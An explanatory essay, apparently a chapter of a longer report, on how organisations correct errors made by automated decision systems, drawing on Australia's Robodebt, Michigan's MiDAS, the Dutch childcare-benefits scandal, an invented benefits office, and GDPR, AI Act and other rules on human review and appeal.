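Some people don't know that they can appeal. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* quotes the Centre's complaint that dispute bodies are "Europe's best-kept-secret". The Centre obviously wants to become better known, but its later figures support the point. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. By then it had begun to accept disputes about Instagram and suspended accounts, and user groups had encouraged people to apply, so the increase surely doesn't mean that platforms became that much worse.

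Patients face a similar problem. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a vendor's blog post, mentions a KFF survey in which many insured people were confused by their coverage and didn't know how to file an appeal. Others may know how but choose something quicker. The Inspector General's 2022 report notes that patients can pay for the treatment themselves or go without it. Patients who do either look the same in the appeal statistics as those who agreed with the denial.

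Help from someone with experience and a reason to persist can make a big difference to an appeal. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, cites a nursing-home operator who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and said they won every time. He earns money when residents stay, so he had a stronger incentive to help than a neighbour or relative might. His experience doesn't show that patients without such help would win as often, because he may have chosen the strongest cases.

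This evidence gives plausible reasons for not appealing but doesn't show how common each one is. Measuring that would require comparing people who appealed with people who had equally good cases and didn't. The invented office could start with the 400 claimants in its random sample, since it already has to contact them for payslips. It could ask whether they read the letter, understood the reason and knew the deadline, then put the same questions to a sample of people who did appeal. Only about 56 of the 400 would have been wrongly refused, so the office could estimate only roughly how common each obstacle is.

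## How errors are corrected, in one case and across all cases

Appeals officers in the hypothetical benefits office reversed 240 of the year's 3,000 wrongful refusals. The other 2,760 claimants will probably get their money only if the office looks for them, and it has no reason to look until somebody works out that many of the refusals have the same cause.

### Six levels of correction

An office can correct an error at six levels, and it can stop after any of them. The table illustrates them with the invented case of the hotel cleaner, who had two paydays in one month. The software counted both payments as one month's pay. In this example, a housing office uses the benefits office's income figures.

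| Level | What the office does | What stays wrong if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Replaces the double total with her average earnings | The refusal, until someone decides the claim again |
| Decision | Reverses the refusal and pays the arrears | The housing office still has the double total |
| Copies | Sends the right figure to everyone who received the wrong one | The software will double her wages again in the next month with two paydays |
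| Rule or model | Has the vendor change the calculation | Everyone whom the old calculation wrongly refused |
| Past decisions | Reopens every refusal with the same fault | Late fees and debts that people ran up while waiting |
| Compensation | Pays for those losses | Harm that money can't undo |

An appeal usually deals with the first two levels. The appeals officer may have no power over the other four, and may not know that the housing office has a copy.

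### From a cluster of appeals to a repair

Suppose the fault that affected the cleaner, matching wages to the wrong months, caused 60% of the 3,000 wrongful refusals. Correcting it across all cases takes six steps.

1. Someone notices a signal. An analyst sorts the 240 successful appeals by cause and finds that 144 came from people on four-week pay. She can do this only if appeals officers record specific causes. If they had ticked "new evidence supplied" because claimants sent in payslips, the fault would look like a problem with claimants' paperwork. Overrides and complaints can provide the same signal.
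2. The analyst looks for the cause. She runs the software again on the cleaner's claim with one payday moved into the next month, and the refusal becomes an award. She gets the same result with several other claims.
3. A manager decides whether to pause the system. The fault produces about 150 wrongful refusals a month, so waiting three months for the vendor's fix would add 450. But he needn't switch everything off. About 200 refusals a month involve two payments from one employer, and caseworkers can decide those themselves in 100 hours, or 80% of one full-time job.
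4. The analyst identifies everyone who may be affected. She searches the year's refusals for the same pattern and finds 2,400. In 600 of them, the claimant's income was above the limit even when averaged correctly. The other 1,800 are wrong.
5. Caseworkers reopen these claims without waiting for anyone to appeal. The office already has the pay dates, so it can recalculate and pay. A letter inviting people to apply again would miss many of them, for the same reasons that they didn't appeal.
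6. Somebody checks the repair. The vendor's new version should approve the 144 claims that succeeded on appeal and still refuse the 600. A second caseworker re-examines a sample of reopened claims, and the analyst watches the refusals in the next month with two paydays. She also confirms that the housing office has the new figures.

If the successful appeals come evenly from all causes, the results are as follows.

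| Cause of the wrongful refusal | Total | Won on appeal | Repaired by reopening | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage-matching fault | 1,800 | 144 | 1,656 | 0 |
| All other causes | 1,200 | 96 | 0 | 1,104 |
| Both | 3,000 | 240 | 1,656 | 1,104 |

Reopening one group of claims therefore corrects almost seven times as many refusals as a year of appeals did. The roughly 2,250 claims that caseworkers still have to reopen would take one caseworker three-quarters of a working year, at 30 minutes each. The figure of 1,656 is a maximum, because a real search would miss some people and caseworkers would make some mistakes.

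It includes 36 people who had a good case but lost their appeal. An office that treats decided appeals as closed would leave them out.

The even spread is also an assumption. If people on four-week pay found it harder to appeal and won only 50 of the 240 successful appeals, reopening would correct 1,750 refusals. But the fault would then account for 21% of successful appeals instead of 60%, so the analyst could easily overlook it. Correction across cases can therefore do the most good when appeals are least likely to prompt it. The fault would still show up in the random sample of 400 unappealed refusals, where it would account for more than 30 of the 56 wrong refusals.

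### Records that make the search possible

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) call a decision process reviewable if it leaves the records people need to examine it afterwards. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether they would have decided the same way. A court can therefore ask which facts an official considered, or which data went into a model, without understanding how the model works internally.

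They divide the process into four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. The table applies these stages to the benefits office.

| Step | Records the office needs | Stage that produces them |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Specific reasons for overrides, complaints and successful appeals | Decision-making and investigation |
| Cause | Each claim's inputs, output and software version; the vendor's specification | Decision-making and commissioning |
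| Pause | Contract terms on faults and suspension | Commissioning |
| Affected people | Pay dates as well as monthly totals | Decision-making |
| Reopening | Letters, payments and the names of everyone who received the result | Decision-making |
| Check | What the vendor changed, when, and how the new version performed | Model building and investigation |

Finding the affected cases takes much more work when records are missing. If the office had kept only monthly totals, the analyst couldn't have identified the claimants with two paydays. Caseworkers would have had to reopen all 19,743 refusals still in place after the appeals, which would have taken nearly seven years of one caseworker's time.

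Cobbe and colleagues stress that the records must show what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. In the benefits office, an intake clerk fills in whatever the claimant left blank. If the file doesn't show who entered a wrong figure, the analyst may blame claimants for a clerk's mistake.

They also warn against recording everything. Large files on vulnerable people create privacy risks, and investigators may not find the relevant page among thousands. Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them. This advice is sensible but hard to apply in advance, since someone designing the office's database might have thought pay dates were redundant. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every input that affected the output for as long as the office might have to reopen the decision.

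Cobbe and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it in a working organisation. They acknowledge that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

### Retraining on appeals and overrides

The wage-matching fault is in a fixed rule, so the vendor can rewrite the rule. If the software used machine learning, the vendor might instead retrain it on cases that appeals officers or caseworkers had corrected. These cases come with a second, often better-informed decision, but they aren't a random sample.

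If the vendor labelled every overturned refusal as a mistake and every other refusal as correct, the new model would be trained to repeat 2,760 wrongful refusals. Training it only on appealed refusals would overstate how often refusals are wrong, because officers overturned 40% of those, while only 15% of all refusals were wrong.

The model could also learn to favour people who find it easier to appeal. In an earlier example, the office wrongly refused 1,000 people who had help with forms and 1,000 who didn't, and 400 of the first group and 100 of the second won appeals. The training data would contain four times as many corrected mistakes from the first group, although the office had made equally many in both. If an adviser's address on the form revealed who had help, the model could learn to approve those people more readily.

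The vendor could give more weight to cases from people who rarely appeal. In this example, each successful appeal would count as 2.5 cases if the person had help and ten if they did not, so each group would count as 1,000 cases. But the office would have to know how likely each group was to appeal, and weighting would not correct for payments made in error, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

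A model retrained on overrides learns the habits of the staff who made them, including their mistakes. If caseworkers override 3,900 outputs and 1,900 of those changes are mistakes, nearly half of the overrides would teach the model the wrong decision. It is safer to use appeals and overrides to find out where to look for errors, and to retrain the model on randomly selected claims that caseworkers have decided again from the full file. The office's sample of 400 would probably be far too small for retraining, so producing suitable data takes a lot of staff time.

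### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at every step from the signal to the reopening of past decisions. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, published its findings in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), first describes the practice before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Staff then examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer.

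Under Robodebt, the department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible. After the online system launched fully in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notifications a week. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The software's central calculation was income averaging. It divided the amount an employer had reported, often for a whole year, evenly between the fortnights in that period.

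1. She earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 and correctly declares no income.
2. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each.
3. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The software concludes that she received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights.
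4. It demands A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty of A$260, from someone who owes nothing.

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The invented office has the opposite rule, so it should have averaged the cleaner's wages. Whether averaging is correct depends on the law, and in each case the software calculated something other than what the law required.

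### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that someone owed money. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

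Many people didn't respond, in some cases because the letter had gone to an old address. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% had made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would apply averaging to most people. Others confirmed that the annual figure was right and got a debt because nobody had warned them that the software would average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

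### Rulings that corrected one debt at a time

The department had warnings before and after the launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the main association of welfare charities had explained the fault to the minister in writing.

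The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but accepted the departments' account, and in April 2017 he reported that the system calculated debts accurately. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

The department could have stopped Robodebt much earlier by acting on the reasoning of the tribunal that heard appeals. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. In March 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, asked the department to address specific questions of law. The department sent a submission that did not consider whether averaging was lawful, and did not attend the hearing. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt.

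The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case and went on using averaging for everyone else. Very few of the debts reached the tribunal, so it lost little by complying. It defended the practice by saying that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging. The 114 decisions give this argument some force, but a department that believes the law is unsettled can appeal to get an answer, and this one never did. First-level decisions were unpublished, whereas an appeal would usually have led to a published one. An internal recommendation from May 2018 opposed a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

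The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that the lack of appeals protected the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. The lack of appeals also kept the rulings from other recipients, who could have used them in their own cases.

The department corrected one debt to avoid correcting the rest. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish it. The department could have defended averaging and got a ruling, but it chose to recalculate her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case.

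The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In November, nearly three years after the newspaper reports, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. The department was settling a second court case at the time. *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, from iTnews, quotes the Commission's observation that the coded rules would stay in place until people changed them. The software could not have detected this fault itself, but many people knew about it by then.

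### Ten years to repay and compensate

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, whether or not the person had appealed. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the scheme's total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the refunds and cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion.

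Recipients had also started a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group. Its first settlement led to payments in September 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the total at about A$112 million, and its *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid. The lawyers appealed in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026.

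Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) divides the A$548.5 million settlement into A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. They would receive an average of A$3,800 each if nothing is deducted from the A$475 million. They make up less than a quarter of the people who had received debts, though some of those people may not have been eligible.

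Payments should begin before the end of 2026, more than ten years after the first pilots. The government also has to stop the compensation from causing new losses. Under changes described in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the payments won't count as income, so they won't reduce recipients' benefits.

Carney puts the total cost at A$2.4 billion. Most of that is money the government should never have demanded, so not all of it is a loss in the usual sense. But the scheme was supposed to save money, and the two settlements alone cost about A$660 million.

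### What the Royal Commission concluded

The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it criticised the ombudsman, the tribunal and other oversight bodies as ineffective. Better records would not have been enough, because some of the officials who had the legal advice and the tribunal's decisions worked to keep the problem hidden.

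Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address correcting errors across cases. The Commission recommended that the departments have a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions, as Australian law now requires. It also recommended that staff generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, and suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

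The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined how four agencies use tribunal rulings. Most had no agency-wide approach to learning from them, and sometimes left tribunal cases mainly to their lawyers. They learned especially little from cases they settled before a ruling, though an agency may settle because it expects to lose. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior managers on trends in rulings and settlements and on how often the tribunal overturns agency decisions.

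A similar dispute arose while the Ombudsman was finishing that study. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts affected by income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. In October the department announced that it would review these debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's. The department was open about this, unlike in Robodebt, but it was still applying a method to people's debts that the tribunal had questioned.

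Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt have restored ways to correct individual decisions but neglected systemic harm. He has a personal stake, since the department ignored his own ruling. The apportionment dispute partly supports his argument, because the tribunal's decision did not settle how the department would treat everyone else.

### MiDAS and its error rates

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment system that Huq cites, involved a similar mistake with wages. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the system's fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The several reported error rates cover different cases.

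| Share reversed | Which cases |
|---|---|
| 93% | Some of the automated fraud findings, in a state review reported in December 2016 |
| 85% | 40,195 fraud findings that the computer made and nobody appealed |
| 47.5% | The first 14,454 cases reviewed in 2017, all with some staff involvement |
| 44% | 22,589 fraud findings that the computer started, an investigator handled and nobody appealed |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 85% and 44% are the final results, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of its 62,784 unappealed fraud findings. These results exclude 4,955 cases resolved through appeals, and they don't measure errors across all unemployment claims or how much fraud MiDAS missed.

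A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. In the agency's assessment of its own mistakes, most people in the reversed cases had received benefits to which they weren't entitled but had not intended to commit fraud. Its earlier figures for cases with staff involvement, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), point to a different problem. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed as proof that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some of these reversals may mean only that it lacked proof.

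The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, but took until August 2017 to finish the review. It reopened cases that nobody had appealed, and it owed people more than $20.8 million in refunds. MiDAS stayed in use for years. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract for a replacement that would take another two years to launch. An agency can reasonably keep software after stopping its most harmful function, as long as it checks the other functions.

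### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Much of the damage in the Netherlands came from the tax authority's rule that parents had to repay their entire childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The authority applied this rule for years and also treated many of the parents as fraudsters. Suspending the benefits department's risk model in July 2020 could not correct these earlier decisions, though it could prevent new harm.

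Appeals often failed because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. An analyst looking for a cluster of successful appeals would therefore have missed the problem. Carney cites Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the Dutch scandal and similar failures elsewhere and attributes them partly to complicated rules and appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and limited interest in examining government algorithms closely.

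The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then, the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, so that parents could get some money without first proving every loss. But parents who had lost more still needed individual assessments, which take much longer. Redress has cost billions of euros and was unfinished in 2025, five years after it began.

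## What the law requires of organisations that use these systems

Australia's welfare department could comply with each tribunal ruling and still keep averaging everyone else's income, because a ruling bound it only in that case. Legislators can in principle demand more. Their rules cover who must evaluate the system, what staff must be able to do, what right of appeal people have, and what the organisation must correct.

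The table compares six sets of rules as they stood in late 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law. Britain has its own version, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. M-25-21 is a White House memorandum to American federal agencies, and California's privacy regulator wrote the last set for businesses.

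| Rules and status | Who must evaluate | What staff must be able to do | What appeal people get | What must be corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, since 2018 | The organisation, before risky processing | Review meaningfully, or stricter rules apply | Human intervention and a chance to contest, mainly where software alone decided | Wrong personal data, including copies sent to others |
| AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | The vendor; public bodies and some firms also assess effects on rights | Understand, disregard and override outputs | An explanation, but no appeal | Faulty systems |
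| UK rules, since 5 February 2026 | The organisation, before risky processing | Review meaningfully, or safeguards apply | Human intervention and a chance to contest, where nobody reviewed meaningfully | Wrong personal data, including copies |
| Canadian directive, in force | The department, with expert peer review above the lowest impact level | Make the final decision at the two highest levels | Existing routes, which the department must explain | Nothing specific, though departments must monitor outcomes |
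| M-25-21, practices due by April 2026 | The agency, with a reviewer who did not build the system | Interpret outputs and intervene | Timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate | The agency must stop using a system that does not comply |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | The business | Interpret outputs, weigh other information and change the decision, or the rules apply | An opt-out, or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision | Wrong personal data, on request |

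### Which systems fall outside the rules

The AI Act could exclude the system that refused the hotel cleaner, because the refusal came from a simple mistake in adding up wages and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. M-25-21 has a similar exclusion. Robodebt's averaging was also ordinary arithmetic, so a law limited to machine learning could fail to cover a repeat of it. The GDPR and the Canadian directive also cover systems that follow fixed rules.

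Coverage also depends on who runs the system. M-25-21 governs federal agencies' own activities, so it would not have applied to Michigan's unemployment system or to Cigna's doctors. California's privacy rules apply to businesses, not public bodies. If the invented benefits office were run by the state of California, neither set of rules would protect the cleaner, and she would have to rely on benefits law and the constitutional right to a fair hearing.

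The rules also differ in how easily they can be changed. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued a year earlier, and a later administration could replace it just as easily. The GDPR is a statute, but it may change too. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes a European Commission proposal from November 2025 that would change Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, from an individual right into a list of conditions under which an organisation may automate decisions.

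### Who has to evaluate

All six sets of rules give at least part of the evaluation to the organisation that wants to use the system. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body to describe, before first use, whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Private firms that provide public services, assess credit or price life and health insurance have the same duty. Other private employers do not, even if they use a high-risk hiring tool. New York's hiring law requires a separate auditor, but for a much narrower test.

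Canada's method is the most precise. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the data and the people affected, and publishes the result.

1. The answers about risk produce a raw score. More points mean a larger possible impact.
2. The answers about precautions, such as consultation and data checks, produce a mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score.
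4. The result, as a share of the maximum raw score, sets the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, while at Levels I and II the software may decide alone. From Level II upwards, the department must also have experts review the system, and it must publish at least a summary of their findings. The experts can come from universities, other government bodies or a specialised contractor.

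If the invented office scores 104 out of 200 on risk, or 52%, it is at Level III and a caseworker has to decide every claim. Earning the deduction would lower its score to 88.4, or 44%, which is Level II, and the office could then legally remove caseworkers from the process. The deduction gives departments a reason to take precautions, but the precautions that earn it may not help catch a double-counted wage. The department also fills in the questionnaire itself, so an official who wants to automate has a reason to answer optimistically. Peer reviewers could notice this if they see claims and appeal records as well as the department's own documents.

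M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies must test such systems before launch, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

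None of the six requires a trial like the one in Colorado, in which social workers decided some randomly chosen cases without the software. An organisation can therefore meet its evaluation duty without learning whether the software makes its decisions better or worse.

### When a human reviewer counts in law

The AI Act, the Canadian directive and M-25-21 require organisations to provide human review. Article 22 of the GDPR and the British and Californian rules instead set special rules that apply only when human review is absent. An organisation can avoid these special rules by adding a reviewer, but whether this works depends largely on whether a court accepts the review as genuine.

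*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit meets the third condition. Decisions that meet all three are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the article still applies if a caseworker approves every output.

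Newer rules give more detail on what separates real review from token review. In California, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority proposed in a draft that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. Under the UK's new Article 22A, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

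These tests assess the reviewer's working conditions, not how many errors she catches. The caseworkers in the invented office could pass all of them because they have the file, the training and the authority, yet they reduced the number of wrong decisions only from 5,000 to 4,900. Since a high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that a review was token, courts need other evidence, such as time records, records of which files were opened, and written reasons. A review time of 1.2 seconds per denial, as reported at Cigna, would easily show that the review was token.

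### When somebody else's score is the decision

A company can also claim that it only supplies a score and that its customer makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, took that position after a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong, but it told her little about how it had calculated the score.

If SCHUFA, the credit agency, was right that only the bank had made a decision, the loan applicant could not have obtained an explanation of her score from either of them. The agency would have had no duty to give one, and the bank did not know how the score worked. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal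 almost every time.

The ruling brings credit agencies, as well as lenders, within Article 22. It also makes an agency's legal obligations depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as a decision if one bank follows it automatically, but only as information if another bank's staff investigate further. An agency that doesn't know how its customers use its scores therefore can't easily tell which rules it has to follow.

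### The fine on Uber

In its largest case on automated decisions, the Dutch authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over drivers whose accounts the company's software had deactivated between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group lodged in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

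Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud, such as apparent detours to raise fares, and deactivated drivers with low ratings. A deactivated driver could earn nothing through Uber. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the investigation and explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

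Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that its policies include human review and a way to dispute them, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The authority says that computers did sometimes permanently remove drivers with low ratings. Uber has appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land notes that close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge by May 2026.

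The appeal may clarify whether a process for disputing decisions afterwards can replace review beforehand. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first. That is difficult for fraud checks, because a company may need to block a suspicious account within minutes. But a driver who wins his dispute after a week has still lost a week's income. One compromise would let the software suspend an account for a few hours and require a person to confirm any longer suspension. The current law has no such time limit.

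Uber calls the fine disproportionate partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it understates how many people the systems affected. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, or €1.78 billion. A fine tied to turnover can deter even a very large company, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the company did.

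### What people can demand before and during an appeal

Article 22 helps people most when no one has reviewed their case. If Uber's software alone deactivates a driver under the contract or consent exception, he can demand human intervention, give his side and contest the decision. If an employee had properly reviewed the case and still made the wrong decision, the driver would have none of these rights under Article 22. A benefits claimant can usually still appeal under administrative law, but a rejected borrower or job applicant may have no other way to appeal. Human review and a right of appeal catch different errors, so it is odd for the law to treat one as a substitute for the other.

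The AI Act covers decisions that people make with a system's help. As the National Law Review points out, a recruitment or disciplinary system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision, so it does not provide a forum in the sense used earlier.

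In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The court held that she must be given an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. An algorithm's formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court soon afterwards ordered a credit agency to supply proper information within four weeks.

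That is an improvement on the disputes in Idaho and Houston, where secrecy kept people from examining the calculations that affected them. But the court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would not show the cleaner the double count, so she would do better to use her separate GDPR right to a copy of her data.

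Most of these rights help only people who know about them. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

### South Africa's relief grant

A South African case shows what happens when people can appeal but whoever hears the appeal cannot consider new evidence. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic and now pays R370 (about $23) a month to working-age adults without enough money to support themselves. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and asks banks whether money has come into the applicants' accounts.

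Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, describes how the rules became stricter. From August 2021, people could appeal only electronically and could not submit new evidence. From April 2022, they also had to apply online, and if the bank check and the database check disagreed, the bank check prevailed. At the same time, the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 (it later rose to R624). Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The lower income limit may explain part of this fall, so the fall does not measure how many eligible people the software or the online form kept out.

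A bank deposit does not show whose money it is or why it arrived. Two lawyers at the Centre for Applied Legal Studies give an example in Daily Maverick. An unemployed woman collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral, and the software treats it as her income. In an ordinary appeal she could submit the funeral bill. Under the grant's rules, officials deciding an appeal could consider only what was in her application, so even a careful official would probably have refused her again. During the case the state conceded that the appeal process did not allow further evidence. Twala concluded that the process was therefore too narrow and would need to become a complete rehearing that allowed new evidence.

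*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two organisations that brought the case put the databases' error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99%. If a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical of those refused, at least 32 of every 100 appeals ended in the wrong result, so the high rejection rate would not show that the first decisions were good. Both figures come from one side of the case, and the 33% may not be a share of all refusals. The department called bank verification "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" (Daily Maverick, 2026).

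In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the SRD grant's rules unconstitutional, including the online-only application and the automated bank and database checks. Beyond finding the system inaccurate, the judge concluded that the authorities had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep out "deserving and qualifying people", as quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). If he is right, better software would not have solved the problem, because the errors were keeping the government within its budget.

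The High Court's findings are not final because the government has appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, and whether the existing kiosks and helpers were enough. The court had still not ruled when the Department of Social Development later told parliament that it could not finalise its plans for a permanent grant until the judgment was given, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

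Section 71 of South Africa's data protection act is similar to Article 22, and the Global Center on AI Governance raised it before the appeal court. But the organisations that brought the case relied mainly on the constitutional rights to social security and equality, which let them challenge the design of the whole process. Unlike most complaints about a single automated decision, a successful challenge of this kind changes the rules for everybody, including people who never appealed.

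### What has to be put right

European law is more specific about correcting the record and its copies than about the other levels of correction described earlier. Under Article 16 of the GDPR, the cleaner could make the office correct inaccurate data about her. Under Article 19, the office would then have to tell the housing office and anyone else who had received the data about the correction, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. She could also claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the regulation. Her case would still be difficult, because each recorded payment was correct and the mistake was in the monthly total.

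The AI Act addresses faults in the rule or model. An organisation that believes its high-risk system threatens people's rights must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities, and the vendor must fix or withdraw it. This would protect later claimants who are paid every four weeks, if the Act covered the software.

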